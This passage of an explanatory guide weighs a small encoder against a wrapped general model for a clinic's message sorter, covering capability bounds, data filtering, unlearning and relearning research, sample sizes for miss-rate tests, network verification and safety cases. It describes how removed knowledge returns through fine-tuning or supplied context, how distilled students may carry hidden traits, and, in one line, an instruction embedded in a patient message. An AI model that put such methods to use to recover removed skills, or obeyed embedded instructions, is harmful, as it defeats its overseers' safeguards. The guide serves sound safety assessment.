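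3. Make copies of urgent messages that differ only in the patient's name, spelling or closing line. A large change in the urgent score suggests that the model has learned something irrelevant.
4. If the student writes text, ask it questions outside its task before and after training, and compare it with a student trained on outputs from an unprompted copy of the teacher. Repeat this for the exact version the clinic plans to use, because Yanagisawa and colleagues found that traits could surge and fade during training.
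5. For a generative student with an open-weight teacher, consider the search method that Hu and colleagues developed. It looks for the hidden instruction that best predicts the training data, then has the model put it into words. In their number experiments, 18 of the 20 instructions it recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. It even worked on some datasets whose trait the student hadn't learned, so a positive result calls for more testing of the student.

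## Showing what the small model cannot do

The clinic's checks on a distilled model look for habits it may have picked up. If the clinic is building a small model partly for safety, it also needs evidence of what the model cannot do. A capability bound is a claim, backed by such evidence, that the model cannot do something, rather than an instruction not to do it. For example, the clinic might claim that its sorter cannot give a patient medical advice.

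The value of a claim that a small model cannot do something depends on who might try to break it. If the model sorts patients' messages, a patient can only send it messages, but a contractor can change the software's settings, and a thief with a copy of the model file can retrain it. Showing that the model can't do other tasks also doesn't rule out mistakes in its own task. A model that can't write advice can still label a description of a heart attack "prescription".

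### Five grounds, from strongest to weakest

| Ground for the claim | What would undo it | The clinic's encoder classifier | The wrapped general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final layer has only five outputs | Replacing the layer and retraining | Holds | Doesn't apply, since its final layer scores every token it can write |
| The training data never covered the subject | Training on the subject, or supplying the information in the prompt | Holds for subjects missing from the base model's training text | Holds at most for subjects the provider filtered out |
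| Software restricts a language model's output to the labels | Changing a setting | Not needed | Holds while the setting is on |
| The model has few parameters | Better training of a model the same size | Adds little | Doesn't apply |
| Instructions tell the model to keep to its task | A message that gets round them | Not needed | Limits access, and does so imperfectly |

The five-label layer comes first because the limit it sets doesn't depend on how the model behaves. The model calculates five scores and nothing else, whatever a patient writes. An engineer can confirm this by reading the model's design, without testing it. A thief could replace the layer and retrain the model, but could do this just as well with the free public encoder. The clinic's copy adds only what the model learned from patients' messages, which is mainly a privacy risk.

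A fine-tuned chat model restricted to the five labels by constrained decoding would limit a patient just as much. But if a developer later removed the restriction so that the model could explain its choices, its old abilities would be available again without retraining.

The same is true of the wrapped general model, though it has the advantage that its parameters stay on the provider's machines, so a thief at the clinic could steal only the account key. That would give the thief access to the whole model, subject to the provider's filters, until somebody cancelled the key.

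A low parameter count is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model's abilities also depend on its training, and training methods keep improving. On Wactorz, some small models already sorted requests about as well as Claude Sonnet 5. The clinic's current model file won't improve by itself, so a test of what that model can do stays valid. But if the clinic claims that no model of this size could do something, it has to check that claim again whenever it moves to a newer base model.

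Instructions come last because they don't remove any of the model's abilities. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models set up for one purpose refuse requests outside it, across several languages and subject areas. All fell far short of refusing reliably. Adding to the prompt improved the results substantially without further training, and newer models may do better. The clinic's sorter doesn't depend on refusals as long as software limits its output to five labels, but a general model that drafts replies to patients would depend on them.

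### Knowledge the model never acquired

A model can't recall facts that its training text never contained or implied. Developers can therefore limit what a model can recall by filtering a subject out of the data before training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

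A small classifier first marked each token in the training text as medical or not. In one version, the model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In another, the researchers also replaced each of those tokens with a blank marker. They compared both versions with the usual approach of removing whole documents, which discards more harmless text and misses medical phrases in documents on other subjects.

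To measure the effect, they worked out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest model with blanked-out tokens. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, with a figure of about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while an unfiltered model of the same size did clearly better. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

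Filtering out medicine would be a poor choice for the clinic, because its sorter needs some medical knowledge to recognise urgent messages. The clinic could still claim that its encoder lacks knowledge of other subjects, but only if the encoder's maker has published what the encoder was trained on. Even then, the published list may not reveal everything the encoder learned. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

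For a general model, the clinic would have to rely on the provider. Rathi and Radford say most leading laboratories do some basic filtering for safety. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported that the developers who had mentioned such filtering had not given precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results.

In the best-known test of filtering on larger models, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The more selective filter passed suspicious documents to a classifier for a second check, and used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject, and the researchers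 found no loss in unrelated abilities.

The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid the suppression methods.

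### What filtering does not prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models, which had never learned the facts, did well when the prompt included the summary.

The researchers were able to block this with circuit breaking, later training that disrupts how a model processes a chosen subject. But none of their models withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. The five-label sorter doesn't have this weakness, because a patient who pastes a textbook chapter into a message still gets only a label.

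Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour. They suspect that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question but not to be rude. A clinic that wants a small model to draft polite replies therefore can't rely on removing insults from its training text.

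How long the ignorance lasts depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about one billion parameters, then fine-tuned the model on medical research papers. After 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one three-thousandth of the text used in *Deep Ignorance*, it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did.

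However, Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked theirs questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can answer questions about their content. The model in *DETER* was also much smaller and was trained on only about 20 billion tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi then tried a stronger method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that pushed the model away from predicting medical documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. That is still only 0.010% of the tokens it had already trained on, and the model eventually caught up under every method they tested.

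Small encoders seem to be especially easy to retrain. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained encoders with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, leaving out a sensitive group. Skill on that group fell, especially in the larger models, while skill on other proteins changed little. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost skill with modest compute, and the smallest models needed the least. Having few parameters can therefore make a model's limits easier to remove, at least for someone who has its weights and suitable data.

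### Removing a skill the model already has

Only the developer of a base model can filter its original training data. Everyone else starts with a model that may already have the unwanted skill. The usual remedy is unlearning, or training the model further so that it stops showing the skill. Rathi and Radford conclude that removing a skill from a base model is extremely hard. Sasaki and colleagues' medical model regained harmful abilities after a little ordinary fine-tuning, and they recommend their method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards.

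In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether unlearning would last if it perfectly removed a skill from a model's behavior. They trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted skill. They trained another model of the same design on only the English half and used it as a teacher, because it behaved as a model that had perfectly unlearned Korean should.

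The bilingual model was then trained to match the teacher's probabilities on both English and Korean text. The difference between the two models shrank almost to nothing, and the bilingual model's outputs no longer showed more knowledge of Korean than the teacher's.

Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, at ten learning rates. They took the best result at each point to simulate a determined attacker. The formerly bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the teacher learned it. But a student that started with random parameters and imitated the same teacher learned Korean about as slowly as the teacher did. The researchers found the same pattern in models of about 300 million parameters, where they tried to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division.

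The likely explanation is that two models can give the same outputs while having very different parameters. To match the teacher, the bilingual model only had to stop using its Korean ability. Much of that ability could remain in its parameters, and a little retraining would restore it. The student that started with random parameters had no Korean ability and learned only from the teacher's outputs, which taught it English but hardly any Korean.

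In practice nobody has a perfect teacher, since making one requires training a new model without the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues instead made imperfect teachers with three existing unlearning methods, and trained a randomly initialized student on each one's outputs. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on filtered data.

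The student's resistance depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the best unlearning method left a teacher that got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. Another method left a teacher that scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student gained less resistance.

Training a student from random parameters costs about as much as training the original model. The researchers' cheaper alternative, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts with a damaged copy of the unlearned model and trains it to imitate the undamaged version. The damaged copy's parameters are

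*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*

Here *θ* stands for the unlearned model's parameters and *N* for random numbers. The developer chooses *α*, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the original to replace, and *β* to set the size of the noise. With *α* at 0 the copy is undamaged, and with both at 1 it is completely random. More damage makes the unwanted skill harder to recover, but repairing the wanted skills then takes more computation.

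At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, to show which skills to keep and which to remove. Perfect filtering would require a label for every document.

UNDO was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters. It made suppressed knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between preventing recovery and preserving general knowledge.

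One likely reason is that the researchers could repair the model on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google had used to train it. They had to keep *α* at 0.25 because at 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, about the score expected from guessing. Nobody has yet shown that UNDO works as well on a large commercial model as it did on the small ones.

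These results matter to the clinic mainly if it wants a small chat model for drafting replies. If it downloads a trained model and teaches it to imitate a cautious teacher, the model may behave perfectly and still keep most of its earlier skills. A pruned model may also keep skills that its behavior doesn't show. Training from random parameters would support a much stronger claim about what the model cannot do, but the clinic has too little text for that.

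### The relearning test and its weakness

The Korean experiment ended with a relearning test. In such a test, the tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on a skill it supposedly lacks and measures how quickly it learns. Almost any model will learn something with enough training, so the tester has to compare it with a similar model that never had the skill. If the tested model learns much faster, it probably still had the skill in some form.

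If the model learns slowly, the tester can say only that these particular attempts were slow. Failure to bring out a skill doesn't prove the skill is absent. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that other attacks would probably recover more. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods could hold up against some kinds of retraining and fail against others.

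A deeper problem is that learning speed doesn't depend only on what a model knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Given an input *x* of either 1 or −1, the model outputs *a* × *b* × *x*. It lacks the skill of returning *x* itself.

If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the model always answers 0, so its answers contain no information about *x*. One training step of the right size raises *a* to 1, and the model is then always correct. If both parameters are 0, the model gives the same answers as before training, but it can never learn by ordinary training because changing either parameter has no effect while the other is 0.

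Similarly, researchers can rewrite a real network's parameters so that all its answers stay the same but it learns faster or slower. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models from *Deep Ignorance* and retrained them. After they rewrote the filtered model, it learned its training questions about as fast as the unfiltered one. When they rewrote the unfiltered model instead, it learned more slowly than the filtered one.

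This seriously challenges the claim that filtering makes models hard to retrain, but doesn't settle it. The retraining was far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original experiment, and the filtered model still did somewhat worse on questions it hadn't trained on. Rosati and colleagues also say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful, but they object to treating the absence of information as a guarantee of slow relearning.

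A very small encoder from the BERT family showed a similar effect. After the encoder had unlearned a classification task, it took 280 training steps to recover it, while a rewritten copy took only 25. An encoder that had never trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps, but one with random parameters needed more than 1,000. General training on language had already made the task much easier to learn.

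The clinic would therefore gain little from a relearning test on its sorter. An encoder is quick to retrain for other sorting jobs, but that speed doesn't affect the claim that the installed sorter can't write advice, which is based on its final layer.

The test would be more useful for a small chat model. The tester could choose a harmless skill that resembles the worrying one, try several training settings, and compare the results with those of the unmodified base model and a model that never had the skill. They should also report which parts of the model they trained and how hard they searched for good settings, since Rosati and colleagues show how much such choices can affect the result.

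### One limited component in a larger system

Some critics of capability bounds object that we can infer little about a system of several models and tools from a limit on one component. The objection is fair. Suppose the clinic's pharmacy software automatically renews repeat prescriptions for every message the sorter puts in the prescription queue. The sorter still only chooses a label, but that label can now cause the clinic to supply medicine. A patient who discovers which wording leads to the prescription queue could get a refill that no nurse has reviewed.

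Limits on a model's knowledge are the easiest to lose when the model is combined with other components. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions when given the right passage, so a search tool or a better-informed model could supply what they lacked. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the search tool directly, in which case the model may add little to the danger, but it would no longer be true that the combined system lacks the knowledge.

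A small model's limited outputs can also limit what a larger system does, as long as nothing bypasses them. A choice among five labels carries at most log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of information. If the reply software receives only the label and sends one of five standard acknowledgements, the patient's wording can affect only which acknowledgement it sends. But if the software passes the original message to a general model that drafts a reply, that model can write anything in response, and the sorter's five labels don't prevent this even though the sorter works as before.

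The clinic can answer the objection by writing down what happens after each label, including which programs receive the original message and what they can do without a person's approval. It needs to review this list whenever it adds a connection. For example, if it sent uncertain messages to a general model, the encoder's limit would no longer apply to those messages.

The clinic should make the same list if it uses a wrapped general model as the sorter. The two designs restrict the queues equally when their settings are correct. A wrong setting on the encoder could send messages to the wrong queue, which is dangerous. On the general model, it could also let free text through to the software that reads the labels.

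## Testing the model and arguing that it is safe

The sorter can return only five labels, but it can still return the wrong one. To find out how often it does, the clinic has to test it on real messages, and it should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. Suppose the clinic decides that the sorter must miss fewer than 1% of urgent messages, or fewer than 50 a year. A miss is an urgent message that the software neither labels urgent nor sends to a nurse for checking.

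### How many messages the test needs

If the sorter misses a proportion *p* of urgent messages, its chance of getting through *n* randomly chosen ones without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sorter that misses exactly 1% would get through 100 urgent messages without a miss 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 is weak evidence. The clinic needs enough messages that such a sorter would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

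0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

With 299 urgent messages and no misses, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

Only one message in 200 is urgent, so nurses would have to read about 60,000 randomly drawn messages, or 22 days of the clinic's mail, to find 299 urgent ones. At 15 seconds each, that would take about 250 hours. Because the number of urgent messages in a sample varies by chance, the clinic would have to plan for about 66,000 messages to be 95% sure of finding 299 urgent ones.

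Sampling only the messages that the sorter didn't flag saves surprisingly little reading. Suppose it flags 45,000 messages a year and leaves 955,000, of which 50 are urgent. A random sample of a fraction *f* of the 955,000 would miss all 50 with probability (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *f* is 5.8%, or about 55,500 messages.

Testing on messages that staff escalated at the time is much cheaper, but the result applies only to the kinds of urgent message that staff noticed. The urgent messages they overlooked are probably harder for the software too. The clinic could use escalated messages for early tests and pay for the random sample once, before the sorter goes live.

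Several messages from one patient about the same problem provide little more evidence than one, so the sample should include only one of them. Wrong labels also matter at this level of accuracy. If nurses had wrongly marked 2% of the 299 messages as urgent, a perfect sorter would appear to miss about six. As in the comparison of the two designs, a nurse should reread disputed messages without knowing the sorter's answer.

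### When the sorter misses a few

If the clinic allows up to *k* misses, it has to add up the chances that a sorter with a 1% miss rate would miss none, one, two and so on up to *k*:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* messages from *n*. The smallest test that satisfies this grows quickly with the number of misses.

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Random messages to read, on average |
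|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59,800 |
| 1 | 473 | 94,600 |
| 2 | 628 | 125,600 |
| 3 | 773 | 154,600 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 209,800 |

If a sorter misses one of 299 urgent messages, the clinic can claim only that the sorter's miss rate is below 1.6%. With three misses, the figure is 2.6%. The clinic has to set the size of the test and the number of misses allowed before it starts, because adding messages until the result passes gives a bad sorter more chances to pass by luck.

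The smallest test also fails many good sorters. A sorter that misses 0.5% of urgent messages, half the limit, would pass the smallest test only 22% of the time and the largest test in the table about 57% of the time.

Many sorters won't come close. The encoder in the earlier example caught 184 of 200 urgent messages, which shows only that its miss rate is below about 12%. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses, but the clinic also needs a limit on unnecessary checks, because a sorter could avoid every miss by sending nurses every message. It is easy to test whether a sorter meets that limit. If it flags 10% of 2,000 random ordinary messages, the true share is probably within 1.3 percentage points of that.

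### Testing each kind of urgent message

The overall result supports only much weaker claims about particular kinds of message. If a tenth of the 299 urgent messages are about breathing, the sorter got about 30 of those right, which shows only that it misses fewer than 9.5% of urgent messages about breathing. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, nurses would need 299 such messages, and they would have to read about 598,000 random messages, or seven months of mail, to find them.

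Testing several groups also makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. If the sorter's miss rate is exactly at the limit in five groups and the clinic tests each at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one group passes when it shouldn't is up to 23%. Keeping the overall chance to 5% requires testing each group at 99% confidence, which takes 459 urgent messages per group with no misses.

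Few clinics could manage this, so they will probably have to accept a looser limit on the miss rate for each group. For example, testing 59 urgent messages with no misses supports a claim that the rate is below 5%.

### A general model can pass the same test

These calculations use only the number of urgent messages in the test and the number the sorter missed, so they would be the same for any model. Suppose the clinic fixes the version, prompt and settings of a general model and restricts its output to the five labels. If that model gets the same 299 messages right, the clinic can claim a miss rate below 1% with the same 95% confidence, even though the model can also write software.

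Some randomness in the model's answers does not invalidate the test, as long as the clinic runs each test message once, the same way it will run live ones. The test then measures the average miss rate, including the effect of chance.

Either an encoder or a general model could behave strangely on some rare message that the test didn't include, so this possibility alone isn't a reason to prefer the small model. With either design, if a fault affects one urgent message in 5,000, a test with 299 urgent messages has only about a 6% chance of including an affected one.

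The general model can even make it easier to run a large enough test. Suppose nurses have found 800 urgent messages by random reading. If the developer trains the encoder on 500 of them, 300 remain for the final test, and the encoder must miss none to pass. If the developer instead uses 25 to improve the general model's prompt, 775 remain, and the model can miss up to three and still pass.

### What the small model still offers

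The clinic holds the encoder's file, so it can be sure that the model it runs is the one it tested. Every day, software can compare the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, with that of the tested version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI products that depend on another company's model. That company may change the model without notice, which undermines the evidence from earlier tests.

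A provider that offers fixed versions solves much of this problem, until it retires the version and the clinic has to test a replacement. The clinic still has to trust that the provider is running the version it says it is. Answers can also vary between identical requests, as Jev's did. These advantages come from controlling the model file and the computer it runs on, so a clinic could also get them by running an open-weight general model on its own machines.

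The clinic may have to correct the encoder's scores before using them. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the messages that score 0.20 for urgent are urgent. Training on extra urgent messages makes the scores too high. Suppose the training set had 500 urgent messages and 5,000 others, so the odds that a message was urgent were 1 to 10. In the clinic's mail, the odds are 1 to 199. The developer can correct a score by multiplying its odds by (1/199) ÷ (1/10), or about 0.05.

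A score of 0.22 means odds of about 0.28. The correction lowers the odds to 0.014, so about 1.4% of messages with this score should be urgent. That is still above the threshold of about 1% for a nurse's check. The correction assumes that the scores were accurate for the mixture of messages in training, which the clinic should check on a random sample.

Some general models, such as Jev, also return scores. If a model doesn't, the developer has to rewrite the prompt to change how many messages go to nurses, then test it again.

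The encoder also has fewer ways to fail. With five labels it can make 20 kinds of mistake, only four of which involve mislabeling an urgent message. Constrained decoding limits the general model to the same 20 mistakes, but the provider's service may go down, or its safety filter may block a message about an overdose. The clinic can deal with both by sending a message to a nurse whenever no label comes back. The clinic will find it harder to rule out that the general model will follow an instruction inside a message, such as a line from a booking app that reads "treat as appointment request". That line might mislead an encoder too, but only because it resembles the text of other appointment requests.

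### Proof for very small networks

For a very small network, an engineer can sometimes prove that no permitted input will produce a certain output. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a proof method and tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu built from neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still use those networks to compare proof software. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the aircraft, and five outputs score the possible advisories.

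Researchers check ten properties of these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per property.

A tiny network shows how such proofs work. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. One neuron calculates *x* − *y*, the other calculates *y* − *x*, and each returns 0 if its result is negative. The network then adds the two results. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high to prove it. The software then considers two cases. When *x* is at least as large as *y*, the second neuron returns 0, and when *x* is smaller, the first one does.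 The total can't exceed 1 in either case, so the property is true for every possible input.

Each neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools calculate tight limits so that they have to split only a small fraction of the neurons. The general problem is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are therefore usually incomplete, which means that their proofs are valid but they may fail to prove something that is true.

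The competition also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but tools only had to check whether changing the pixels of one particular picture could change its label. Even these checks can take too long. The leading tool attempted 60,000 of them on six much smaller image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, and ran out of time on 2,994.

Language models are even harder to verify. Encoders and general models both use the transformer design, whose attention layers multiply changing quantities together. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe proof for transformers as "at a very early stage". They tested their method on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a cut-down version of BERT. For each text, they calculated how far the numbers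 representing certain words could move before the label might change. Their method gave more precise answers than the previous best one on most tasks, but took longer.

The competition's closest match to the clinic's sorter is a medical text classifier with about 4,000 parameters and two possible labels. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, which the small network then classifies. Its developers reworded each sentence in several ways and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions. The tools then tried to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. Such a proof covers only the small network's behavior inside the box, not the language model or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

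Proof software can be wrong as well. The winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, but the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid example. They counted no such results for the second-place tool, which its developers had written in two months using Claude Code, and 94 for the fourth-place tool.

Better tools won't let the clinic prove what it most wants to know, because nobody can define an urgent message as a range of numbers. In a similar example from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), proving that a network still recognises one picture when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 reveals little about how it will perform in the rain.

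The clinic can get a modest guarantee more simply by having ordinary software send every message containing "chest pain" or "can't breathe" to a nurse before the sorter runs. An engineer can confirm this rule by reading a few lines of code, and it works with either design.

### Whether an assessment needs a stated use

Any test covers only certain conditions. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general model as a whole is intractable because, without a defined operating domain, it has too many possible applications. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

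Khlaaf therefore wants developers to define an operational design domain and assess the risks of each intended use separately. The assessment would consider who uses the system, how harm could arise and which groups might suffer most. Khlaaf also distinguishes between doing a job as specified and being safe. The clinic's model could do its job by labelling most messages correctly and still be unsafe if urgent messages wait too long.

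This is a strong argument against choosing a general model based on good results in the provider's own tests. It is much weaker against the clinic's wrapped general model, which has a stated use and can go through the same assessment as the encoder. The small model's advantage is that its developer has to define the task, since nurses must agree on labels before training can start, whereas a busy clinic could write a prompt for a general model and skip that work.

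Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case need not be restricted to one use, and that for the most capable models it will often cover a wide release with open-ended use. Their sketch of a safety case relies on an inability argument, that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million a year.

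To show this, a developer has to show that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require. Counting failures, as the clinic does, would by the same arithmetic take about 30 million years of use without such an event. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that it would be sufficient. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, and that critics think such cases can give false assurance.

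The two positions are compatible because they concern different harms. Khlaaf wants to examine all the harms that could come from one use, while Buhl and colleagues consider a few extreme harms across every use. Even if a provider made a sound case that its model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, the clinic would still not know whether the model recognises an urgent request for an inhaler.

### Deriving the operating domain from data

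The clinic's specification sets out its domain in words, such as messages in English from registered adults. That leaves out much of what makes one message different from another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to build the domain from recorded examples. Each example is a point described by several numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. A new case gets a closeness score αᵢ for each recorded example, from 0 for very distant to 1 for identical. The method combines them as

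α = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ)

If a new case has scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three nearest examples and almost zero for the rest, α is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. The case is inside the domain if α reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using examples held back for the purpose and a limit on how many valid cases the threshold may wrongly exclude. If the developer also has examples that belong outside the domain, the method shrinks the area around nearby points until the domain excludes those examples.

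A clinic could use this method to detect unfamiliar messages and send them to a nurse. If the clinic accepted wrongly excluding 2% of messages, nurses would receive about 20,000 extra messages a year. But it would first have to turn each message into numbers, probably with a neural network encoder. Christensen and colleagues avoided neural networks for detecting unfamiliar cases because such a network would need its own training, safety argument and operating domain. They tested their method on artificial data and an aviation problem, so their results don't show how well it would work on text.

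The clinic can run this kind of check in front of either design by comparing new messages with those from its own test. The encoder therefore has less of an advantage than it might seem, although the clinic can also compare new messages with the encoder's training set, which it can't do for a general model whose training data it has never seen. With either design, the check will miss some dangerous messages, such as a request for an inhaler refill from a patient who is getting worse, which looks much like hundreds of ordinary requests.

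### Two safety cases for the clinic

The clinic can organise all this evidence using AMLAS, a method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. The method's six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Following it in full is a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to software that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

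The table summarizes the safety argument for each design, assuming that both sorters passed the 299-message test and that the general model runs on the provider's machines. The main claim in both arguments is that the sorter misses fewer than 1% of urgent messages within the domain in the clinic's specification.

| Stage and claim | Case for the encoder classifier | Case for the wrapped general model | Which design can support it |
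|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: the clinic knows how a wrong label could harm a patient | A list of what happens after each label, including who reads each queue and when | The same list, plus what happens if the provider sends no label | Both |
| Requirements: the 1% limit is strict enough | Nurses' review of the limit, and the miss rate when staff sort messages by hand | The same | Both |
| Data: the task examples used in training suit the clinic's patients | Records of the 20,000 labelled messages, but not of all the text behind the base model | No access to the provider's training data | Encoder only |
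| Data: most of the urgent messages nurses found were available for the final test | Training used 500 of 800 | Improving the prompt used 25 of 800 | General model only |
| Learning: another engineer could repeat the training | The base model, training code, settings and labelled messages | Only a record of the prompts that the developer tried | Encoder only |
| Verification: the miss rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence | No misses on 299 random urgent messages | No misses on the same messages | Both |
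| Deployment: the installed model is the one the clinic tested | A daily check of the file's fingerprint | The provider's promise about a named version | Encoder only |
| Deployment: a wrong setting can't make the model write free text | The design of the final layer | A test showing that the restriction works while it is on | Encoder only |
| Deployment: messages outside the domain go to a nurse | Ordinary software checks language, age and attachments first | The same software | Both |
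| Deployment: the clinic can change its definition of urgent within a day | Only by adding keyword rules until it retrains the model | A new sentence in the prompt, followed by a new test | General model only |

The clinic can make more claims about the encoder, but the safety case for either model rests mainly on the same test. The encoder's clearest advantage is its five-output layer. The clinic could check the installed file just as well if it ran an open-weight general model on its own machines. The claims about data and training fit the encoder partly because the York team designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. With a prompted model, the clinic has much less to inspect at those two stages and must rely more on verification.

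Neither case is convincing if the person who built the sorter also chose the test. AMLAS requires the clinic to keep the verification messages away from the development team and to check that the data covers the people the clinic serves. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

The 1% limit needs a justification too. The natural comparison is with staff who sort messages by hand, but Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many of the existing systems used in such comparisons never went through formal certification. If receptionists currently miss 5% of urgent messages, a sorter that misses 4% is an improvement, but the clinic still has to decide whether 200 misses a year are acceptable.

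Before relying on either sorter, the clinic can run it alongside staff without acting on its labels. This would reveal problems that tests on archived messages can't, such as a queue that nobody reads at weekends.

### How regulators treat the choice

American and European rules depend mainly on what the maker intends the software to do, so both designs start from much the same position. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law excludes software for administrative support such as scheduling, and this exclusion may cover sorting appointment requests. It is less likely to cover picking out urgent symptoms.

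Another exclusion covers software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. A message sorter fits this exclusion poorly, because professionals can't review its decision while a message sits unread in the wrong queue. A company that sells the sorter may therefore need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whichever model it uses. The requirements are less clear for a clinic that builds a sorter only for its own patients. Practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice don't have to register as manufacturers, but other rules may still apply to them.

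A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the agency asks the manufacturer to describe each planned change, explain how it will make and test it, and assess the benefits and risks. An encoder's maker could propose retraining it twice a year on new messages with the same five labels, and releasing each version only if it passes a fresh test.

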